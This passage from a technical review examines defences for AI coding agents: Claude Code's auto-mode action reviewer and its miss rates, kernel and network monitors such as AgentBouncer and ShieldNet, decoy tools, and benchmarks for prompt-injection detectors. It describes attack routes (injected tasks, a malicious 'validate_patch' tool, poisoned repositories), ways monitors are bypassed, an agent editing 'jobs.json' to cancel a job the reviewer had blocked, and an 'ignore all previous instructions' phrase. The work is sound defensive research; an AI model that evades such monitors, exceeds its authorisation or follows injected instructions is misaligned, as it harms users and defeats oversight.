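| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The exemption for file edits explains part of the gap between this result and Anthropic's 17%. In the test environments, files inside the project folder recorded the state of jobs, services and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited these files instead. In one example, the reviewer blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent could remove the same job from `jobs.json` without review.

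On a real computing cluster, editing a local file would not normally cancel a job, so the test may exaggerate how often this matters. Ji and colleagues point out that the exemption is more dangerous in projects whose files control live systems. Users can review such an edit later in version control, but another program may already have acted on it.

Even among the actions it reviewed, the reviewer missed 70.3%, largely because Ji and colleagues chose harder cases. They gave authorised and unauthorised targets very similar names, so the right decision often depended on who owned a job or which system it ran on. The agent could look this up, but the answer would be in a tool output that the reviewer never receives. Anthropic's description of auto mode includes the example of an agent that picks a job because its name is similar, and Anthropic intends the reviewer to block that action. In the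 stress test, auto mode missed 17 of 32 unsafe job-cancellation actions.

Anthropic's examples of overeager actions came from ordinary work, and someone had already noticed that they were wrong. They probably included more obvious violations, such as a force-push that the user never mentioned. Ji and colleagues say their miss rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's and does not contradict it. An operator whose users give precise instructions might see a miss rate closer to Anthropic's, while vague requests on a crowded shared system would be more like the stress test.

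The reviewer also seemed to respond more to the breadth of an action than to whether the user had authorised it. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target, but 77.6% when the wording could cover many targets. This trend is only suggestive, because the mix of tasks differed between the groups and the pattern was weaker within each task. From low-impact to high-impact systems, the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

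Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%. The test used one agent model, simulated commands and a single run of each request. Claude Opus labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would only change the overall miss rate to 79.6%, so labelling errors of that size can't explain the result.

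### Changes up to October 2026

Anthropic has since changed the reviewer's rules and the information it sees. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default reviewing model is now Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the reviewer more context about the repository after outside researchers attacked the system. The reviewer now receives the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether code is being uploaded to a public, private or trusted destination. This restores some of the information the reviewer loses by not seeing tool outputs.

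The rules also now distinguish between hard and soft denials. A hard denial applies even if the user asks for the action, and the built-in one covers data exfiltration. An exception or a user message that specifically describes the action overrides a soft denial. Under Anthropic's current rules, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. If the reviewer recognises an action as exfiltration, a mistake about consent should therefore no longer be enough to permit it. For soft denials, the reviewer still has to judge whether the user's words cover the action.

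Some of auto mode's defaults have become more permissive. In March, its block rules included pushing directly to a project's main branch, but it now allows this in the repository where the agent is working. It still blocks force-pushes and uploads that contain secrets. Operators can make the system stricter by having the reviewer check every shell command that an allow rule would have approved, but this adds delay.

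The reviewer also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that the agent loads. A team can use it to tell both the agent and the reviewer never to force-push. But a stranger's project can include its own `CLAUDE.md`, which may let the stranger give the reviewer instructions. Anthropic guards against a similar risk by ignoring auto mode rules in a project's settings files, since a downloaded project could otherwise approve its own commands.

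Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Newer versions also make it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

The August announcement includes several new tests, but it does not repeat the March measurement on real overeager actions. It also does not mention any change to the exemption for in-project edits, which accounted for 51 of the 115 misses in the stress test.

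## Watching what a command does while it runs

An attacker can hide harmful operations in a tool's code if the action reviewer never receives that code. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of `validate_patch`, a tool that an attacker offers to coding agents, for instance through a public marketplace. According to its description, the tool checks whether a patch (a file of proposed code changes) is well formed. It does this and reports the correct result, but it also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file with password data for user groups.

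The agent has a good reason to call this tool, and the tool's output is accurate. Nothing in the conversation distinguishes the call from a legitimate one, so a text scanner or an action reviewer has no evidence against it.

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, measured how much activity escapes checks on tool calls. They replayed 15 fixed actions in an agent harness and compared the checks' logs with a record taken inside the operating system. Together, one check in the harness and another in front of the tool servers evaluated all seven tool calls. The other eight actions wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials, and all eight took effect unchecked.

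### Stopping a system call or killing the process

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact another machine. Each request to the kernel is a system call. On Linux, a program deletes a file with `unlink`, starts another program with `execve` and opens a network connection with `connect`. A malicious tool has to make these calls too, however it is described.

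A defence can hold a system call while it decides whether to allow it. If the defence refuses the call, the kernel never carries out the operation. Alternatively, the defence can let the call proceed, examine the record and kill the process that made the call. Since one call is enough to delete a file, killing the process afterwards may be too late.

In *AgentSentinel*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a defence that suspends a sensitive operation, has rules and a language model audit it, and then resumes or terminates the process. They report that it stopped an average of 79.6% of attacks in 60 scenarios. But when Joos and Pradel tested it, the auditor correctly flagged the deletion of `/etc/gshadow` only after the file was gone. In 24 attacks the full damage occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the process, and in another 37 part of the damage occurred. The two accounts may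 be compatible if AgentSentinel suspends the process only after the kernel has completed the recorded call.

### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer uses a Linux feature called seccomp to hold system calls that involve files, programs, processes or the network. It converts each one into an access request, which names the operation, the resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It then looks for a decision in this order:

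1. **Earlier decisions.** If the language model has already decided on an identical request during the task, AgentBouncer reuses the answer.
2. **Preset rules.** The default profile has 60 rules that allow routine requests, such as running system programs and loading shared libraries. It has no rules that deny anything, although operators can add some.
3. **Earlier approvals of a folder or web address.** When the model allows a request, it can extend the approval to everything under a parent folder, such as a temporary folder that a test run fills with files.
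4. **The language model.** This model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter, decides on whatever remains.

The arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the access request. It judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should deny an unsafe request even if it seems necessary, and allow a safe one that is clearly necessary. Between these cases, the less necessary a request appears, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe.

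Whether an agent should change a file can depend on its task. An agent that is supposed to change the user's Bash settings may need to add a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that Bash runs when it starts, but an agent updating a README does not.

When AgentBouncer refuses a call, the program receives an ordinary permission error and can continue with its other work. The harness also records the refusal in the tool output, which can help the agent avoid the same action later.

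Most network traffic is encrypted, so at the level of system calls, installing a package and sending a stolen password both look like a connection to some address. AgentBouncer therefore blocks direct connections to other machines and routes traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that decrypts web requests. The arbiter can then judge the full web address and the data in the request.

In an average task without an attack, AgentBouncer made 28,167 decisions. The preset rules settled 96.69% of them and stored decisions another 3.28%, which left about 7.8 for the arbiter. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every request to the arbiter would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. With the rules and stored decisions, the arbiter takes about 25 seconds and costs less than half a cent.

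### A test with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel based their attacks on RedCode-Exec, a public collection of risky code. They chose 17 kinds of harm, such as stealing data or opening remote access to the machine, and used five variations of each. They paired each of these 85 goals with a real software bug from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with hidden tests that check the agent's repair. Each goal reached the agent by four routes, which makes 340 attacks:

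- **Prompt injection:** the task description includes a harmful command, presented as an important setup step.
- **Malicious tool:** the agent has an extra tool that does its advertised job and also carries out the attack.
- **Poisoned environment:** a harmful script is already on the machine, and text in the task description calls it a mandatory check.
- **Poisoned repository:** the project contains code that carries out the attack when the agent runs the tests or loads the project.

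The agent was mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding tool that can run any shell command, with GPT-5.6 Luna as its model. An automatic check looked for each attack's actual effect, such as a changed file or a request reaching the attacker's server.

Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with five other configurations. The first two were AgentSentinel and AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules to each tool call, much like the command rules described earlier. Two more used Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's content-screening model, to check only the initial prompt in one case and every tool call in the other. The last was Drift, which uses language models to plan the task and check that each tool call fits the plan.

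The first column of results covers the 340 attacks. The other two come from the 85 tasks without an attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Task success rate | Benign tool calls that failed because of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard on the initial prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% | – |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
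| Drift | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

When applied to tool calls, Llama Guard nearly matched AgentBouncer's attack success rate, but only because it blocked most of the actions the agent attempted. The agent solved one of the 85 tasks, and about three-quarters of the runs ended without a patch.

With only 85 tasks, smaller differences in task success could be due to chance. With AgentBouncer, the agent solved 62 tasks (72.94%), which has a 95% Wilson interval of about 63% to 81%. So the test doesn't show that AgentBouncer or AgentSentinel helps an agent solve more tasks than it would without a defence.

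The attack success rates for each route explain most of the differences in security.

| Defence | Prompt injection | Malicious tool | Poisoned environment | Poisoned repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 5.88% | 89.41% | 0.00% | 20.00% |
| Llama Guard on the initial prompt | 50.59% | 100.00% | 87.06% | 98.82% |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | 0.00% | 12.94% | 15.29% | 17.65% |
| Drift | 34.12% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
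| AgentSentinel | 16.47% | 50.59% | 25.88% | 42.35% |
| AgentBouncer | 12.94% | 7.06% | 15.29% | 7.06% |

Drift stopped about two-thirds of the prompt injections but none of the attacks that used the other routes. When the task description called a planted script a mandatory check, Drift added running the script to its plan.

AgentSpec's apparent success against poisoned environments comes from a rule that refuses every `python` command. The same rule stopped the agent from running its own tests, so it mostly submitted untested code. The remaining results may also overstate how well AgentSpec works, because its developers wrote its rules around RedCode-Exec attacks.

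Besides its timing problems, AgentSentinel didn't give its auditor web addresses or the data sent to them. The auditor classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, while AgentBouncer made that mistake in two. AgentSentinel also didn't record when one program killed another, and 16 of 20 such attacks succeeded.

### Why so few false alarms broke anything

AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one system call in 3.42% of benign tool calls, a higher false-positive rate than AgentSentinel's 2.48%. But only 7.45% of AgentBouncer's false positives made the tool call fail, so 0.25% of benign tool calls failed. AgentSentinel can intervene only by killing a process, so every one of its false positives in these runs made the tool call fail.

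In the attack runs, 78.95% of AgentBouncer's false alarms were refusals to let a command open `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists a machine's users. Commands such as `ls` open it to find the name of a file's owner. If AgentBouncer refuses, `ls` prints the owner's number instead and lists the files as usual. The refusals probably follow from the arbiter's prompt, which names `/etc/passwd` among the sensitive files to protect. So an operator could remove many of them with a single preset rule, but that rule would also let an attacker's program read the list of users.

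### The attacks that still succeeded

With AgentBouncer running, 36 of the 340 attacks succeeded. For 11 of the 17 kinds of harm, no attack succeeded by any route. Most of the 36 did something not clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere.

The arbiter also lacks some of the information it needs. It receives a program's request to write to `~/.bashrc` but not the content to be written, and 5 of the 20 attacks that put malicious code there succeeded. Two more attacks succeeded because of stored approvals. In one, the arbiter had let a harmless command read a file and extended the approval to the whole `/sys` folder, where a malicious tool later read a kernel setting.

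Persuasion may still play a part at this level. Attacks with a justification in the task description succeeded in 24 of 170 cases, compared with 12 of 170 for the other two routes. Like Claude Code's auto mode, AgentBouncer withholds tool outputs from its reviewer, the arbiter. Unlike auto mode, it gives the reviewer the agent's own explanation. The arbiter still refused clearly harmful actions that came with such a justification, including one that would have overwritten cloud credentials as part of a supposedly mandatory check.

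AgentBouncer would probably also do little to protect the project itself. The arbiter's prompt tells it to allow access to files in the agent's workspace, much as auto mode exempts in-project edits. The 85 goals concerned harm to the machine, the user's data or other people, so the results are little evidence of how well it catches sabotaged source code. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that the arbiter may not recognise code that causes damage after the agent has finished.

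### What the protection costs, and who measured it

On tasks without an attack, AgentBouncer raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds, or 79%, and the model costs by 38%, or less than half a cent. The arbiter's answers took only about 25 of the added seconds. Passing thousands of system calls to a separate program probably accounts for much of the rest. AgentSentinel consulted its model about 64 times per task and added 356% to the time and 364% to the cost.

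Removing the arbiter would save that time, but the agent would fail most tasks. When Joos and Pradel denied everything outside the preset rules, no attack succeeded, and the agent solved only 8.24% of the tasks. The attack success rate was 7.65% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and arbiter, so the result does not depend on one model.

Joos and Pradel built both the defence and the test, and adapted some competing defences to their agent. For example, they translated AgentSpec's rules from Python to Bash and changed Drift to work with an unrestricted shell. They took some precautions against favouring their own system, such as leaving known attack targets out of the preset rules. Still, they tested only one agent and did not design their attacks to get past AgentBouncer specifically. Other researchers would need to repeat the comparison before an operator could rely on its exact figures.

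### Rules inside the kernel

Some defences enforce fixed rules in the kernel without consulting a language model for each decision. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent or operator write a rule such as "stop `git commit` unless the tests have passed", and the kernel applies it even when a script calls Git. Operators can load safety rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't weaken them afterwards. ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks and up to 8.4% to that of a Linux kernel build, far less than AgentBouncer added.

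Fixed rules are fast partly because they don't take the user's request into account. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for securing agents, points out that the kernel has no record of that request or of the agent's reasoning. A kernel rule can forbid access to a file or an address, but it can't determine whether an action fits the task unless another component supplies that context. AgentBouncer supplies it to the arbiter, which is also why the arbiter's decisions take longer.

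Even a monitor that runs in the kernel can miss actions. Toyoda and colleagues estimate that a kernel monitor could check 13 of the 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, and a fourteenth in some configurations. But when they ran their 15 test actions with ActPlane, it checked only seven. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it does not monitor. Operators therefore need to know which system calls a product intercepts.

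### Unexpected network traffic

A tool that steals data usually has to send it somewhere. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that examines network traffic while a tool runs and ignores the tool's description. A proxy decrypts web requests, and a program converts the traffic into a timed list of events, such as an address lookup or a file upload. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on such lists, labels each list as benign or as a type of attack.

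In one example, a user asks for the time in Kolkata. The tool answers correctly but also sends dozens of requests to another device on the local network to copy its configuration. GPT-4.1 classified the exchange as harmless because the conversation looked normal, while ShieldNet detected the attack from the network traffic.

Yuan and colleagues inserted malicious code into real tools and tested ShieldNet on them. It reached an F1 score of 0.995 with a false-positive rate of 0.8% for individual recordings, and added about 21% to the running time. The false-positive rate was 2.2% when a tool counted as malicious if ShieldNet flagged any of its recordings. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 reached F1 scores of no more than 0.051 when classifying tools by their inputs and outputs alone.

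F1 is a poor measure here because attacks made up most of the test. An older traffic detector that flagged every benign recording still had an F1 of 0.974. ShieldNet's low false-positive rate is better evidence, but without decryption the rate per tool rose to 89.6%, because the detector often mistook ordinary encrypted traffic for data theft.

ShieldNet may also have learned to detect the test's attacks partly by an extra network signal that a real attacker would not send. Yuan and colleagues made every malicious script send this signal to confirm that the attack had run, and they discarded attacks whose signal didn't appear. The signal is visible in the traffic that ShieldNet received in the Kolkata example. ShieldNet performed well on three types of attack left out of its training, but those scripts sent the signal too. Yuan and colleagues tested ShieldNet without decryption and without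 the event list, but they didn't test it with the signal removed.

ShieldNet can't detect purely local damage, so it would miss the deletion of `/etc/gshadow`. It also raises an alert instead of holding the traffic. In the live demonstration, it checked the latest 100 events after every 50 new ones, so a small theft could finish before the first check.

### Decoy tools

Security teams have long planted fake files and passwords that only an intruder would touch. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) applies this idea to agents by adding three fake tools, one of them named `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`. No ordinary task requires these tools, so an agent that tries to use one has probably followed an attacker's instructions. AgentShield also plants five fake credentials and checks tool calls for them. A third check compares recipients, account numbers and web addresses with lists of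 approved values.

Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield on AgentDojo with 128 attacks in each of four simulated settings. The attacks were in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mix of English and Kurdish. AgentShield flagged 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 that succeeded against GPT-5-mini. But in another of their comparisons, GPT-5-mini carried out none of 512 attacks even without any defence, so the two counts apparently define success differently.

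Most of AgentShield's alarms came from its lists of approved values, which are similar to the list of approved destinations that Rahman and Kim tested. On GPT-4o-mini, these lists raised 120 alarms, compared with 15 for the fake tools, and the fake credentials raised none in the standard tests. Most of AgentShield's detection therefore depends on how complete the operator's lists are.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 runs without an attack, and Rassul and Rashid give a 95% interval of 0% to 0.79% for the false-alarm rate. But the runs repeated 97 tasks five times each, all with GPT-4o-mini, so they cover less variety than one might expect from 485 runs.

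Rassul and Rashid then wrote 48 attacks that assumed the attacker knew something about the defence. AgentShield caught all 43 that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, but missed 5 of the 17 that succeeded against Llama 3.3 and 2 of the 24 that succeeded against DeepSeek-V3. In some of the missed attacks, Llama had added spaces to a bank account number, so it no longer exactly matched the number on the list. Warning the agents that a fake tool was a trap did not reliably keep them away from it.

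An attacker can avoid all three checks by persuading the agent to use a genuine tool with an approved value, for example to email private data to an existing contact. AgentShield checks only the agent's own calls, so it would let `validate_patch` run and miss the deletion.

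## How detectors are tested and what the scores miss

Developers test detectors on anything from single sentences to complete agent runs, so operators can't directly compare the detectors' published scores. Liu's comparison of fifteen detectors uses four public test sets, each containing a different kind of text.

### Four test sets

BIPIA, the oldest of the four, comes from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023). It inserts instructions that the user did not write into emails, news articles, tables and coding answers. The model, which has no tools, answers a question about the text, summarises it or repairs some code, and the test checks whether it also followed the inserted instruction.

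BIPIA's test set contains 86,250 prompts, but Yi and colleagues made them by combining 400 texts with 125 instructions. In the email task, for example, they inserted each of 75 instructions into each of 50 emails at three positions, which gives 11,250 prompts. A detector that recognises an instruction in one email will often recognise it in the others, so the test is less varied than the number of prompts suggests.

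*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) moves the attack into a tool's response. In one case, a user asks an agent for reviews of a dentist, and one review tells the agent to book an appointment. The test starts with the reviews already fetched and checks what the agent does next. The benchmark combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In a second version of each case, an order to ignore all previous instructions comes before the attack. Every case contains an attack, so InjecAgent can't measure false alarms by itself.

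AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), runs a complete agent that chooses its own tools and needs up to 18 calls for some tasks. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four simulated settings, and pairing them within each setting gives 629 attack cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the evaluator because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the evaluator.

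These checks usually give only a yes-or-no result, as *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) notes about several such benchmarks. One AgentDojo attack counts as successful only if the agent both books an expensive hotel and emails the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one but never both, so the attack success rate was 0%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes database records. The benchmark was designed to measure whether agents follow company rules reliably, so it contains no attacks. Detector tests can use its tool outputs as harmless examples.

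| Test set | Text available to a detector | Attacks | Benign text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | An email, article, table or coding answer | 250 instructions, half of them for training | The same texts without an instruction |
| InjecAgent | One prepared tool response | 62 instructions, in two versions | None |
| AgentDojo | Tool outputs in YAML, a format of named fields and values | 27 goals, with interchangeable wordings | Outputs from the same tasks without an attack |
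| τ-bench | Product, order and flight records in JSON, another such format | None | All of it |

### Why detection needs a fixed false-positive rate

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, argue that developers should first choose a false-positive rate they can tolerate and then report how many attacks the detector catches at that rate. Their reason is the base rate, meaning the share of all inputs that are attacks. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that point to real attacks is:

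πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 94.8% of attacks with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. Among 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags about 95 attacks and wrongly flags 999 harmless inputs, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. If the operator lowers the FPR to 0.1% and detection falls to 65.3%, the detector flags about 65 attacks and 100 harmless inputs. It misses about 30 more attacks, but about two flags in five are now correct.

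These two pairs of rates come from Jacob and colleagues' own detector, which they also named PromptShield. They compared it with earlier detectors on about 24,000 inputs. Many studies summarise a detector's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

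| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| InjecGuard (now PIGuard) | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| First Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

The smaller PromptShield model has a nearly perfect AUC but misses more than half of the attacks at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The AUC averages over every threshold, including many that would flag a large share of harmless inputs, and the high-scoring benign inputs that cause false alarms barely lower it. The first Prompt Guard also has a higher AUC than InjecGuard, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at an FPR of 1%. At 0.1%, Prompt Guard catches more, so an operator needs results at the FPR they intend to use.

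Meta reported that the first Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, but on Jacob and colleagues' data it caught 12.8%. At its default threshold it caught 22.8% and wrongly flagged 2.9% of benign inputs, which Jacob and colleagues consider too many for a model provider.

PromptShield's own results need similar caution because its training prepared it for this test better than its competitors' training did. Jacob and colleagues trained it on four ways of attaching an injected task to a text, and most of the same methods appear in the test with different wording and source texts. The test also leaves out tool calls, so it is weak evidence about agents.

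Measuring a very low false-positive rate requires many benign examples. In a set of 585 harmless tool outputs, a detector with a 0.1% rate would flag less than one on average, so the set can't reliably distinguish it from a detector with no false positives.

### Replaying correct tool calls

Liu applied Jacob and colleagues' principle to the outputs that an agent's detector has to screen. AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. To be certain that no output contained an injection, Liu executed these calls in the simulated settings without an attack or a language model. This gave 339 benign outputs.

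Liu then placed an attack wherever AgentDojo allows an outsider to write, such as the description of a calendar event, and repeated the calls. He labelled an output as injected if it differed from the output of the same call in the clean run, and as benign otherwise. With three attack wordings, this produced the 432 injected and 585 benign outputs in the earlier PIGuard example.

Liu first tried a simpler method, searching each output for the exact text of the attack. But AgentDojo splits long text across lines when it writes YAML, so the search missed one of the three wordings and labelled every output injected with it as benign. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

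τ-bench has no place for an attack, so Liu added InjecAgent's instructions to product names, which an outside seller could write in a real online marketplace. He obtained 584 injected outputs this way, and 1,533 benign ones from clean runs. From BIPIA he took 1,200 clean texts and 2,435 with instructions from its test half.

Two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, judged each tool output with the user's request as context. Llama's training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so the model can't have memorised the test.

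The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors and both judges. The false-positive rates are for clean runs at default thresholds. For the detection rates, Liu set each threshold separately for each test set, to give a false-positive rate of 1% on that set.

| Detector or judge | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
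| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
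| Qwen judge | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

An operator choosing a detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which catches almost nothing on AgentDojo at the same false-positive rate. Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks but misses more than 60% of BIPIA attacks. The judges catch 54% to 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors, even though they are given the user's request and are more than twenty times as large.

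Liu's counts also show how often PIGuard may be reacting to the record around an attack rather than to the attack itself. Of the 339 clean outputs, 144 come from places where an outsider could write. PIGuard flagged about 61 of these (42%) before Liu added an attack, and 73% of the injected versions at the same default threshold. More than half of its apparent detections may therefore be outputs it would have flagged without the attack.

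### How well one test predicts another

Liu measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, a statistic unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. It compares every pair of detectors. If C pairs are in the same order on both tests and D pairs are in opposite orders, then, without ties:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

When 15 detectors are ranked by detection, BIPIA and AgentDojo put 53 of the 105 pairs in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, so a detector's rank on one benchmark doesn't help predict its rank on the other (Kendall's τ = 0.01). Agreement is higher between AgentDojo and τ-bench (67 pairs in the same order, τ = 0.28) and between BIPIA and τ-bench (τ = 0.31). Even so, Prismor and Sheltron each do well on one of the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and badly on the other.

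None of these three values differs significantly from zero. But with only fifteen detectors, a significance test could easily miss a moderate relationship, and several of the detectors come from the same developers. The results show that one ranking is a poor guide to another, though the rankings may still be related.

False-positive rates transferred much better between the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation (τ) of 0.67, so a detector that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench as well. False-positive rates on ordinary prose were poor predictors of those on the agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

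### What the detectors had seen in training

To explain why detection scores changed so much, Liu searched published training data for material from the tests. PIGuard's data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. It contained none of the attacks in the test half, which Liu used for the table, so the test was fair by the usual standard. But the same people wrote the attacks in both halves and inserted them into the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard detected 95.1% of attacks in the test half, and only slightly more (97.9%) when Liu included the training half.

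In a second comparison, PIGuard was no better at catching attacks it had been trained on than new ones when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Its training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool responses. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench's product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions it had been trained on and 55.8% of those containing new ones.

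Horizon-Labs, by contrast, was trained on instructions planted in tool responses, and its training data had no known overlap with the tests' attacks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs, and that having seen the attack strings in training matters much less.

The InjecAgent comparison supports the second half of this conclusion well, though only nine instructions were new to PIGuard. The first half is less certain because Horizon-Labs is also newer and larger than PIGuard and reads four times as much text, and any of these differences could contribute to its lead. Training the same model separately on each form of input and comparing the results would isolate the cause, but Liu did not do this. His searches also found only exact copies, and only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough data for such a search.

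### Attack goals that detectors overlook

BIPIA sorts its text attacks by goal. A task-relevant attack changes how the model answers the user, such as by making it reverse the text. A targeted attack is meant to cause a particular harm. A task-irrelevant attack tells the model to do something unrelated and harmless. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of the task-irrelevant attacks. The first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

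Sheltron caught 87% of the task-relevant attacks and 88% of the targeted ones, but only 16% of attacks that planted code to alter the user's system. The Qwen judge did better on code, catching 61% of the system-altering attacks and 69% of attacks that planted code to gather information, but it caught just 1% of the task-relevant attacks. Liu asked the judges about unrequested actions, and a distorted answer may not count as one. He tried only one wording. With a broader question, the judges might have caught more attacks, perhaps with more false alarms.

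For an agent that can spend money or delete files, missing a payment instruction matters more than missing a request for a harmless poem. Yi and colleagues found that models followed task-irrelevant instructions less often than other kinds. An overall detection rate depends on the mix of attack goals in the test, so an operator should check the rate for the goals that would do damage in their own system.

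Sheltron, the only small detector that can accept the user's request, performed worse when Liu included the request. Its detection rate on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and at the default threshold it flagged 69.7% of τ-bench's benign outputs, up from 4.4%. This use is undocumented, and Sheltron's developers may never have trained it for this.

### How far Liu's results reach

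The simulated tools in both agent benchmarks return tidy records, while real agents also read long web pages and messy program output. *PIShield* (2025) reports that several detectors, none of them in Liu's comparison, raised false alarms extremely often on long texts, so results on short records may look too favourable. Liu also chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench, and the detectors might rank differently on attacks placed in a customer review than on attacks placed in a product name.

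The thresholds also favour the detectors. Liu set each threshold on the same benign outputs he used for testing, but an operator must choose one before new outputs arrive. Jacob and colleagues did the same, though they advise others to use separate data. On AgentDojo, the benign outputs used to set thresholds all come from places no attacker can reach. A detector that often flags ordinary emails or reviews would need a higher threshold in practice, and would then catch fewer attacks.

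As with PIGuard, a few high-scoring benign outputs make the Llama judge's threshold unstable. The judge's detection rate on AgentDojo is 55.3%, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%, so its apparent tie with the Qwen judge is uncertain.

Liu did not test commercial detectors that run only on a provider's servers, and all of his attacks are fixed and public. He expects the comparisons that held on both agent benchmarks to hold elsewhere, but not the exact percentages. An operator can repeat the false-alarm half of his method without any attacks by running known-good tool calls in their own system and counting how many outputs the detector flags. This tests the detector on the kind of text it will screen in use.

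### From a missed text to a hijacked agent

A test on BIPIA in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) connects a detector's miss rate with the attack success rate. The detector first screens all the attacks, and the model then receives only those that the detector missed. If m is the share missed and s is the share of missed attacks that the model follows, then:

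attack success rate = m × s

If a detector misses 20% of attacks and the model behind it follows half of those, 10% of attacks succeed. The share that the model follows has to be measured on the missed attacks, because those without obvious override phrases may be easier or harder for a model to resist than the average attack.

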